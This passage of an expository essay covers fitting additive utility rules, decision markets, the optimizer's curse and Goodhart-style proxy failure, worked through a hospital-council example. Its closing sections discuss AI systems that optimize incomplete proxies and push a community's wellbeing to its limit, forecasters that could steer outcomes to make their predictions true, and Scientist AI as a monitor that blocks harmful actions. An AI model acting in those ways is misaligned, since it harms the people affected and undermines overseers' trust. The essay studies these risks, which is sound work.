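Some papers make a weaker assumption, requiring the condition to hold only when S and T have no objective in common. Some also require a rule with no constant term, so the outcome that meets none of the objectives must have a value of zero. The constants in these papers are not interchangeable with the one above.

*A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) studies the version with disjoint sets and no constant term, and lowers its upper bound from the previously published 38.8 to 18.71. *Approximate Modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) proves the best known lower bound, which is 3.

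| Sets S and T | Constant term in the rule | K is at least | K is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two sets | Allowed | 1 | 12.65 |
| Disjoint sets only | Not allowed | 3 | 18.71 |

In the hospital example, leaving out the constant raises the error from 5 points to about 6.7. Without the constant, the rule must score the outcome that meets none of the objectives exactly right, so the difference of 20 is spread over only three outcomes. The best weights are then about 46.7, 36.7 and 10.

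Gnacik and colleagues proved the floor with a function that can be illustrated by a city with ten districts of ten clinics each. The city gets 3 points if every district has at least one open clinic and some district has all ten open. It gets 1 point for any other arrangement with an open clinic, and 0 if every clinic is closed. For any two groups with no clinics in common, the sum of their separate values is within 1 point of the value of opening both groups. Yet any rule that adds up a fixed value for each open clinic, without a constant, is off by at least 2.3 points for some arrangement. With more and larger districts, this minimum error approaches 3 points, which is the error of a rule that scores every arrangement at zero.

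### When the guarantee is too loose

On a scale from 0 to 100, a rule that gives every outcome 50 points is never off by more than 50. With K at 12.65, the theorem guarantees a smaller error than that only if ε is below about 4. The council's ε of 20 would give a bound of 253 points, which is worthless. The constant of ½ gives the council a useful bound because its list is short and its only interaction is positive. That constant doesn't apply to a long list in which some objectives reinforce each other and others replace each other.

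ε is also hard to determine. Twenty objectives have more than a trillion pairs of sets S and T, and testing only two objectives at a time can greatly underestimate it. Suppose each pair of objectives that an outcome meets adds 1 point to their separate values. No test of two objectives will find an interaction of more than 1 point. But if S and T are separate groups of ten, their union contains 100 pairs that neither group contains on its own, so ε is 100, and the best additive rule is off by 25 points.

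The theorem is therefore most useful as a reason not to give up on additive rules just because the list of objectives is long. Measuring a particular rule's error requires comparing the rule with what people want.

### Learning the rule from questions

A good additive rule may exist even if no one knows its weights. The analyst who asked about the clinics one at a time was off by 19 points, although a rule with an error of half a point existed. Each of her answers contained the same small distortion, so her total included it twenty times.

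Feige and colleagues give a method that avoids this by asking about large groups of objectives. Each step compares an outcome with its opposite, which meets exactly the objectives the first fails. For the hospitals there are four such comparisons.

| Outcome | Opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (100) | None (0) | 100 |
| A and B (90) | C (10) | 80 |
| A and C (50) | B (30) | 20 |
| A (40) | B and C (40) | 0 |

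Short waits are in the first column every time, so their weight is the average of the four differences, which is 50. Open wards are in the first column for the first two differences and in the second column for the other two, so their weight is (100 + 80 − 20 − 0)/4 = 40. The same calculation gives the budget a weight of (100 − 80 + 20 − 0)/4 = 10. The method sets the fitted rule's constant to the utility of meeting no objectives, so the errors here range from 0 to 10 before they are centred.

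The method saves no work with three objectives, where it uses the whole table, but with twenty it needs at most 65 valuations instead of about a million. The comparisons come from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, so the effects of the other objectives cancel when the analyst works out the weight of one. For the twenty clinics, the method's rule would be off by less than 1 point.

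If some additive rule is within Δ of the true utilities, the method is guaranteed to find one whose error is at most a fixed multiple of Δ√n, where n is the number of objectives. Quadrupling the number of objectives can therefore double the error. The number of questions grows only in proportion to n. An earlier method by Chierichetti, Das, Dasgupta and Kumar had the same kind of guarantee but required more than n² randomly chosen questions.

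Chierichetti and his co-authors also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case if the number of questions grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The error can still grow as fast as √n, up to a logarithmic factor. So the best additive rule can have a smaller error than the best rule a council could find by answering that many questions.

Feige and colleagues are not discouraged by this limit, because it applies to the hardest possible utility functions, which real preferences may not resemble. If the council's preferences are additive but its answers are imprecise, part of Δ may also be noise, which more careful questions would reduce. They suggest a variant that finds the weights by linear programming, a standard way of solving problems with many linear constraints. This variant lets an analyst add answers as they come in, or require that no weight be negative.

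### Why crude weights often do well

Psychologists have found that additive rules can work well even when nobody has chosen the weights carefully. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which judges predicted a measurable outcome from several numbers, such as a student's later grades from test scores and ratings. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan had compared the judges' predictions with those of two kinds of weighted sum. One used regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past cases, and the other gave every number equal weight. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

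| What they predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

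Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies and beat regression in three. The ellipse study is the most relevant to interactions because its true rule consisted entirely of them. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Equal weights still correlated with this value at 0.97. A sum can follow products this closely when increasing each quantity always changes the value in the same direction, whatever the other quantities are.

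Carefully chosen weights often added little. When Dawes and Corrigan drew weights at random and fixed only their signs, the weighted sums did about as well as models fitted to judges' decisions. Those models did better than the judges they imitated, probably because a formula, unlike a person, applies the same policy every time. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the separate features they had recorded did.

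He says these results hold only if the list contains the right variables and someone knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The variables also need a common scale, since adding test scores in the hundreds to grades between 3 and 4 would be meaningless. Regression predicts better than equal weights once there are about 15 to 20 past cases for each variable. This fits two of the studies: regression did better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients for 11 scores, and equal weights did better in the grades study, which had 90 students for 10 variables.

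Another condition is that the variables must not be negatively correlated, which often fails when people choose between plans. In Dawes's example, X and Y are uncorrelated, and the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 despite their different weights. If X and Y are correlated at −0.5, the correlation between the sums falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. Once a council has discarded every plan that is worse than another in all respects, a remaining plan that is better on one objective tends to be worse on another. The weights then largely determine which plan wins.

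A high correlation can also hide a large error on a particular outcome. Over the council's eight outcomes, equal weights correlate with true utility at 0.88, which would be an excellent result in the table above. But they give the same value to short waits with open wards (true utility 90) and open wards with a balanced budget (true utility 40). Even with the best constant and scale, their largest error is 25 points, five times that of the fitted rule. A planner who broke the tie by choosing the second outcome would lose 50 points, which is exactly 2Δ.

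Equal weights have worked in a public dispute much like the council's. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers gave the researchers Hammond and Adelman three objectives for a bullet: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three objectives. The city council and the other parties accepted it. As Dawes notes, all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to another, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The two objectives about harm were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights nearly gave harm twice the weight of stopping an attacker.

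Researchers have tested additive rules in computer simulations, where they know the true preferences behind each choice. Stewart (1993) found that a rule has to let the value of a scalar objective follow a curve, which he represented by a few straight segments. For example, the first hour off a long wait may be worth more than the last. Stewart (1996) simulated people who left out criteria, confused one with another or gave inconsistent answers. Additive rules still recovered their ideal rankings well if these faults were moderate and the rule allowed for curves. The results were potentially most sensitive to shifts in the reference point, which happen when the form of a question changes what people compare an option with. Because the simulated people had additive preferences, the study did not test what happens when objectives interact.

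Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, tested how well additive rules approximate a multiplicative utility function when options have uncertain results. Simplifying the preferences seemed to do less harm than simplifying the uncertainty. Replacing each uncertain result with its expected value worked well if the estimate of that value was close, but extremely badly otherwise. A later simulation study, *Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty*, found that such shortcuts generally performed acceptably, but some were highly sensitive to the shape of the underlying preferences.

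The worst-case theorems are compatible with this evidence. Additive rules usually put most options in roughly the right order, especially when the options differ a lot and we know whether more of each objective is better or worse. They are much less reliable when the choice is between two close options that combine the objectives differently, as plans X and Y do.

### Checking a rule on held-out choices

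A council can find out which situation it is in by testing its rule on choices that weren't used to set the weights. Suppose it makes sixty choices between pairs of hypothetical plans. The analyst sets the weights using forty of them, predicts the other twenty and compares her predictions with what the council chose.

The test has to include choices that the rule could get wrong. If one plan is at least as good as the other on every objective, any positive weights will predict the choice. Plans whose outcomes are known for sure are not much better, because the fitted rule would pass the test and the interaction would go undetected. The analyst needs gambles like X and Y, where the objectives are achieved together in one and separately in the other.

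Suppose the rule predicts sixteen of the twenty choices. To judge that figure, the analyst should count how many a rule with equal weights would predict, and ask the council some of the same questions twice. If the council reverses itself on two or three of twenty, part of the error comes from inconsistency that no rule could predict. She should also ask how much better the chosen plan was each time the rule missed, since four misses between nearly equal plans matter little.

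The misses may show what is wrong with the rule. They are probably noise if they have nothing in common, but if the council chose the plan that kept both short waits and open wards in all four, the rule is missing an interaction. When the analyst also has utilities for some outcomes, she can average the errors for each combination of two objectives. For the hospitals, the errors (true utility minus fitted value) are as follows.

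| | Wards stay open | Wards close |
|---|---|---|
| Short waits | 5 | −5 |
| Long waits | −5 | 5 |

Errors that are positive on one diagonal and negative on the other indicate an interaction. Its size is the sum of the two positive errors minus the sum of the two negative ones, which is 20. If the rule instead undervalues both very short and very long waits and overvalues those in between, the scale for waits needs to be curved. If the cases it gets wrong share a feature that no objective covers, such as a cut in nurses' pay, the list of objectives may be incomplete.

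Once the analyst has used the wrong predictions to improve the rule, she needs to test it on fresh choices, because the new rule was adjusted to fit the old ones. Twenty choices is also a small sample, since a rule that gets one in eight wrong would still have about a 7 per cent chance of predicting all twenty correctly.

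## Predicting each objective and combining the predictions

A planner that knows what the council wants still has to predict the results of each plan. The effect of an action is the expected utility if the city takes it, minus the expected utility under a stated alternative, so it depends as much on the alternative as on the action. For example, a new clinic could raise expected utility by 5 points compared with leaving the hospitals as they are, but still be worse than spending the same money on nurses.

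### From probabilities to an effect

Suppose the action is to open a weekend clinic, staffed partly by nurses from the wards, and the alternative is to change nothing. Forecasters give the three objectives these chances.

| Objective | Without the clinic | With the clinic | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short waits | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 |
| B: no ward closes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 × −0.1 = −3 |
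| C: budget met | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 × −0.1 = −1 |

If the council's preferences had passed the test for additive independence, the planner would need only these marginal probabilities, and the effect would be 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 points.

The council's formula also contains the interaction 20ab. Its expected value is 20 times the probability of meeting A and B together, and the marginal probabilities only set limits on that. The probability of meeting both is at most the smaller marginal probability, and at least zero or the sum of the marginals minus 1, whichever is larger. It therefore lies between 0 and 0.3 without the clinic, and between 0 and 0.5 with it. The clinic might lower this probability by as much as 0.3 or raise it by as much as 0.5, so the interaction contributes between −6 and 10 points, and the clinic's total effect lies between −2 and 14. If A and B are independent in both cases,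 the probability of meeting both rises from 0.18 to 0.25, which adds 1.4 points and makes the total effect 5.4.

So to tell whether the clinic does good or harm, the planner must also predict how much it changes the chance of having short waits and open wards together. The clinic does harm if that chance falls by more than 0.2, which could easily happen. Without the clinic, the hospitals might achieve short waits mainly in a quiet winter, when the wards stay open too, so the chance of both might be 0.28. With the clinic, short waits might depend on nurses who have left the wards, and the chance of both might be 0.05. The interaction then subtracts 4.6 points, and the clinic's overall effect is −0.6.

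The fitted additive rule, with weights of 50, 40 and 10, needs only the marginal probabilities and gives an estimated effect of 5. But the planner can rely on that rule only when one option leads by more than 10 points.

Forecasters can estimate the missing probability directly, because "waits average under four hours and no ward closes this year" is as easy to check as either half alone. For each plan, the planner needs one probability for every weight in the combination rule, including interaction weights, so a rule with fewer interactions needs fewer predictions.

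For a scalar objective, the planner needs the expected value of the possible results, which may differ from the value of the average result. If a plan is equally likely to produce waits of one hour and five hours, the average wait is three hours, which is worth 30 points on the council's scale for waits. But the two possible waits are worth 40 and 10 points, so the plan's expected value is 25.

### What the action causes

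Each of these probabilities must describe what would happen if the city took the action. Estimates based on records of cities that took it can be very different. Suppose 100 cities have faced the same choice, and half of them had overloaded hospitals, which made them much more likely to open a clinic.

| Cities with short waits | Opened a clinic | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 12 of 40 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
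| Not overloaded | 8 of 10 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All | 20 of 50 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

In both kinds of city, a clinic raises the chance of short waits by 20 percentage points. But short waits are less common overall in cities with clinics, because clinics are mostly in cities that were already struggling. A forecaster who looked only at the bottom row would subtract 4 points from the clinic's score for waits instead of adding 8.

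Statisticians write P(A | clinic) for the chance of short waits in a city observed to have a clinic, and P(A | do(clinic)) for the chance of short waits if someone opens one there. Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death slightly, if at all.

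### Betting on the consequences

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that separates values from predictions, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then bet on whether a proposed policy would raise that measure, and the policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would. Hanson expects markets to forecast well because anyone who corrects a wrong price can profit, and people who know little stay out or lose money. His evidence includes betting markets that consistently beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales.

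The council could set up such a market for each objective. One contract might pay £1 if the clinic opens and waits are short, with buyers refunded if the clinic doesn't open. A second contract on short waits would apply only if the clinic doesn't open. If the first traded at 50p and the second at 30p, the prices would imply that opening the clinic raises the chance of short waits by 20 percentage points. Another pair of contracts could cover short waits and open wards together, and the council would apply its own weights to all the prices.

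Dynomight objects that these prices estimate P(A | clinic), but the council needs P(A | do(clinic)). Suppose a company's chair is deciding whether to fire the chief executive. Traders think a replacement would do slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the chair hates the chief executive enough to wreck the company. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true, so traders may expect a lower share price if it happens, even though they think the firing itself would help. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the same general objection.

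One might hope to avoid this by letting the market decide, so that the choice reveals nothing about anyone's motives. Dynomight answers with two coins:

- Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time.
- Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads. Otherwise it always lands tails.

Each coin has a market. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone in the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If someone discovers that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out, but if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

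*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how a user of the prediction site Manifold ran this as a real market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, until the organiser revealed B's nature a day before the market closed. By the close, the prices were right.

Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last to the end. Each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that the markets close immediately, and an equal chance that the organiser reveals what coin B is. Each event is equally likely to come first. If p is a fair price for coin B, then

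p = ½ × (0.59 + 0.41p) + ½ × 0.59

The term 0.41p is the refund when B turns out to be the tails coin. Solving for p gives about 74 cents, well above coin A's 60 cents. Half the time, the markets close before anyone knows what B is, and the organiser flips the worse coin.

Dynomight proves that no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe if the market refunds all bets whenever the final price is below some threshold. This is because a trader's winnings never depend on what would have happened after a refund. Two traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same amount, even though they disagree about how likely heads is.

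In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions of the coin market produce biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price but before the decision. He recommends allowing people with inside knowledge of the decision to trade, and announcing the timing just before the decision, so that traders needn't worry about later information. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

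The two largely agree about where the bias comes from, but disagree about how often a real organisation can avoid it. A council that votes on a fixed date and has published its figures can probably come close to avoiding it, but a chair with private motives can't, because the traders would need to know those motives.

A commenter on Dynomight's post argues that the market may still choose the best option even if the prices are wrong. Someone can safely overpay for an option that looks unlikely to win, but would lose money by pushing it into the lead without good reason. This is less reassuring for a council that multiplies several prices by its weights, because its result depends on the prices themselves as well as their order.

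### Choosing at random, some of the time

Forecasters may also lie to influence the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The company pays her for improving the forecast for the option it chooses.

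If she is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

The payments in this example come from a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster maximises her expected score on an ordinary question only by reporting what she believes. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that no such rule is enough for a decision market unless every option has some chance of being chosen, because experts have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will try. The solution is to choose at random, give every option a probability above zero, and divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the council has a 98 per cent chance of opening the clinic and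 doesn't open it, the scores for forecasts about not opening it are multiplied by 50. An expert then expects the same total score as if every option had its own ordinary market.

Random choice also deals with Dynomight's objection, provided that the bets apply only to decisions made at random. If a clinic opens because of a lottery, traders can't infer from its opening how bad the hospitals are. A randomised trial of vitamin D likewise removes the link between taking it and wealth.

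The drawback is that the council must sometimes do what it believes is worse. If the clinic is worth 5.4 points, giving it up 2 per cent of the time loses about 0.1 points on average, which is a small loss. But no council would risk even a small chance of a disastrous plan, and forecasters who know this have little reason to think carefully about such plans. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters need not know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every option could be chosen.

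*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to remove the need for random choices by scoring forecasts against a substitute for the outcomes that nobody will observe. The idea comes from methods that score people's reports against those of their peers. The council could instead ask a single expert which action to take and pay her more when the result is better. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that this can work without random choices, including when the decision maker maximises expected value. The council would then get good advice but no separate predictions to check or combine with different weights.

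### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even honest, causal forecasts contain errors, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one whose errors make it look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose that plan should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Their simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whichever option wins will look better than it is. The problem shrinks when the options really differ, as the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction show. (The original paper understated most of them.)

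| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For the council, an error of ten percentage points in the chance of short waits changes the estimated effect by at least 4 points, so errors of about that size are realistic. If three plans each have a true effect of 5.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best-looking plan will appear to have an effect of about 8.8. This overestimate grows when an AI planner can search through many plans. With errors of the same size, theेbest-looking of ten equally good plans is overestimated by about 6 points, and the best-looking of a thousand by about 13.

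The correction is to move each estimate towards what is normal for plans of that kind:

corrected = average + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects across plans, and e is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. If past plans had an average effect of 2, and s and e are both 4, the planner should move each estimate halfway to the average. An estimate of 14 then becomes 8.

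When all the errors are equally large, this correction changes the values but keeps their order. It can reverse the order when some plans are harder to predict than others. Suppose the plan estimated at 14 is untried and has an error of 7, and a familiar plan is estimated at 10 with an error of 4. The corrected values are about 5 and 6, so the familiar plan ranks higher.

The planner can estimate s from the estimates themselves. If their variance is 32 and the error variance is 16, the true effects account for the other 16. Statisticians call this kind of method hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article on decision trees, published a year later, both use it. The method corrects only for random errors. If forecasters are too optimistic about every new scheme, the planner cannot detect this bias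 from the average for past plans.

### Agents that predict first and weigh afterwards

In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2017), Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun trained an agent to make this kind of calculation for every move in the shooting game Doom. For each possible action, a neural network predicted how the agent's health, ammunition and number of kills would change over shorter and longer periods. The agent multiplied these predictions by weights, added them up and took the action with the highest total. Changing the weights could switch the same agent from hunting enemies to collecting supplies without retraining. A version of the agent won a Doom competition held in environments it had not seen before.

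Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced at about the same time, put this approach on a firmer mathematical footing. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled and energy used. The agent learns ψ, the expected future total of each feature if it takes an action and then follows a particular strategy, with later amounts counting for less. The value of the action is then

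Q = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + wₙψₙ

When the weights change, the agent can recalculate this value for every strategy it has learned and take the action with the highest value under any of them. This is at least as good as following any one of the old strategies. It may still be much worse than the best strategy for the new weights, because each ψ is calculated as if the agent will keep following a strategy it learned for some other purpose.

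Both methods predict one total per feature, so, like marginal probabilities, their predictions miss an interaction unless someone adds the combination as another feature.

More recent systems learn the features as well. Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) used a related method, which represents many possible rewards in advance, to train a model to control a simulated human body. The model could then produce suitable movements for a new reward without further training.

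### Where preferences belong in training

Developers of most prediction models face this choice in a simpler form. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to admit, and sending home someone who is seriously ill is nine times as bad as admitting someone who is well. The developers can train the model to give accurate probabilities, and the hospital can then admit anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of being seriously ill. Or the developers can build the preference into training by making errors about seriously ill patients count nine times as much, and the hospital can then admit anyone who scores at least 50 per cent.

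If the model knows the same things either way, the two methods admit the same patients. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that it often won't, because changing what training rewards also changes what the model learns. He treats training as a trade-off between better predictions and the cost of learning finer distinctions, which includes limited capacity and the usual penalties on complexity. In his argument:

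1. Building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning finer distinctions.
2. The model therefore learns fewer of them, so its probabilities have the same average but lie closer together.
3. Someone who chooses the best action for each probability never gains from having less spread, whatever their preferences, and may lose.

It follows that developers should train for calibrated probabilities and apply preferences afterwards. (Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen.)

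For example, suppose the accurate model divides 200 patients into two equal groups, with a 5 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of serious illness. The hospital sends the first group home, including 5 patients who are ill, and admits the second, including 70 who are well. With the costs above, the total is 45 + 70 = 115. In the extreme case, the other model can't distinguish the groups and gives everyone the average chance of 17.5 per cent. The hospital then admits all 200 patients, including 165 who are well, at a cost of 165. Changing the cut-off afterwards can't separate the groups, because every patient has the same predicted chance.

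The first step of the argument is its weakest. For the common method of weighting errors, Gans shows that the required condition holds throughout only if neither weight is greater than 1. Weights of 9 and 1 therefore fail it, although they express the same preference as weights of 1 and 1/9, which satisfy it. Larger weights make errors matter more relative to the cost of learning, so they may lead the model to learn more. Gans also assumes that one of the two models is more informative than the other in every respect, though each might be better at different distinctions.

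Gans's main theorem covers a single yes-or-no outcome, whereas the council has three objectives and an interaction. The theorem also assumes that people will use the probabilities correctly. Gans accepts that if busy doctors can't find and apply the right cut-off, a model that already accounts for how bad each kind of error is may lead to better decisions. The case for separation is strongest when preferences are disputed or likely to change, because a new council can then replace the weights and keep the forecasts.

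### AI systems that only forecast

Some researchers want to take the separation further and build AI systems that predict but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system would consider many theories, its answers should remain uncertain when several explanations fit the evidence. It could help with research. It could also act as a safeguard by estimating the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

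The council could ask such a system for the chance of short waits and open wards if the clinic opens, then apply its own weights. But a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If the system predicts that a ward will probably close, its nurses may look for other jobs, and the ward may close because they leave. A forecast that the ward will stay open may also come true, because it may persuade the nurses to stay. A system that tried to be right by any means could choose whichever forecast was easier to fulfil. The council can reduce this problem by asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but the forecast is only useful if someone reads it.

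Adding a search for the plan with the best forecast, such as the highest probability of meeting one binary goal, would also bring back much of what the proposal tries to avoid. The combined system would pursue a goal even if the forecaster has none, and it would suffer from the optimizer's curse.

A year ago, AI forecasters were already close to the best human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 0.101 for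 the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already have closed.

These scores are mostly for questions about what will happen, such as whether a price will rise, but the council needs to know what would happen under each of its options. A forecaster could do very well on the benchmark by learning that cities with clinics have longer waits, without knowing whether the clinics cause them. Testing its causal predictions is harder, because the city either opens the clinic or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other option. The most direct test would compare its forecasts with the results of decisions made at random.

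## What happens to objectives left off the list

Every calculation so far has assumed the council's three objectives cover everything it cares about. Suppose the council also objects to hospitals cutting nurses' pay, and a cut would take 60 points off any outcome, but this objective was left off the list. The planner finds two plans. One achieves short waits, open wards and a balanced budget by cutting pay. The other achieves short waits and open wards without cutting pay, but overspends. The council's formula gives the first plan 100 points and the second 90, so the planner recommends the pay cut, even though it is worth only 40 to the council.

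Staff are a hospital's largest cost, so many of the plans that achieve all three objectives will cut pay. The harder the planner searches for the last 10 points, the more likely it is to find one that does. The loss is still at most twice the rule's largest error, but the council can't calculate this bound because its table has no column for pay.

This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Omitted objectives mostly cause harm because a measure that tracks the goal in ordinary cases stops tracking it in extreme ones. A measure can also fail because the best-looking option scored well partly by luck, as in the optimizer's curse, because the measure accompanies a good result without causing it, or because people learn to game it.

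### A model of incomplete lists

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each measured by a number, and more of each is better, but she can describe only J of them to an AI system, where J is less than L. The system therefore works from a proxy, a scoring rule that depends on those J attributes and rises with each of them. All L attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once these are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower limit. The system gradually changes the world within these limits, raising the proxy score until it reaches its maximum, or forever if it has none.

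In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Each attribute is measured by a number, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5.

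Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for wellbeing, for a total value of 16. Wellbeing is very hard to measure, and the designers list only revenue and engagement. If the system raises these two together and takes equally from diversity and wellbeing, the site passes through the following states.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy score | True utility |
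|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. Then it does harm, and utility falls by almost 2 points while the proxy score rises by its last 0.14 points.

Giving an attribute the wrong weight does much less damage than leaving it out. If the designers had listed all four attributes but given revenue and engagement double weight, the system would have settled at about 6.3 for each of those and 3.2 for each of the others. That state is worth 19, only 1 point below the best. Each extra unit of revenue uses more resources than the one before, so the system still gives a share to an attribute with half its proper weight, though it gives nothing to one with no weight.

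Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalizes this result. If optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. Otherwise the system could still increase the proxy score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and using the resources to raise a listed one, so the state wouldn't be final.

Whether that is a disaster depends on how low the limits are. In the example, they are zero, so the sum can never be negative. If the designers listed any three of the four attributes, the site would end at 17.3, which is below the maximum of 20 but above its starting value.

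The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It concerns the set of feasible states worth at least some level u, and whether that set is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, the set is bounded if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

- For every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact.
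- For every u, every incomplete list with a continuous proxy that rises with each listed attribute, and every omitted attribute, there is some level B such that if the attribute's lower limit is below B, full optimization drives utility down to u or lower.

Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no bound. In the example, suppose wellbeing can fall to −300 and every point below zero frees one unit of resources. (The original rule can't apply below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive, so harm would use up resources.) A system that optimizes the other three attributes then has 400 units to use. It raises each attribute to about 11.5, which doubles the proxy score from 17.3 to 34.6, and utility falls to about −265. If wellbeing could fall further, so would utility, because the harm grows in proportion to the resources freed, while the listed attributes grow only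 with the square root of the resources used.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler condition under which the theorem applies. Utility and resource use must both be sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources must shrink towards zero as an attribute grows.

### Where the assumptions fail

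The model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. Nurses' pay competes with the council's listed objectives because money saved on pay can hire emergency doctors, but the view from the hospital windows probably doesn't. If reducing an omitted feature wouldn't improve anything on the list, the planner has no reason to reduce it, but also no reason to protect it from side effects.

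The proxy must also keep rising as each attribute increases, so the council's binary objectives don't qualify. Once it is certain that waits will stay under four hours, the wards will stay open and the budget will balance, a deeper pay cut adds nothing to the score. The scale for waits doesn't qualify either, because it gives no extra points below two hours. If every objective on a list can be fully met, an optimizer gains nothing by going further once all of them are certain to be met.

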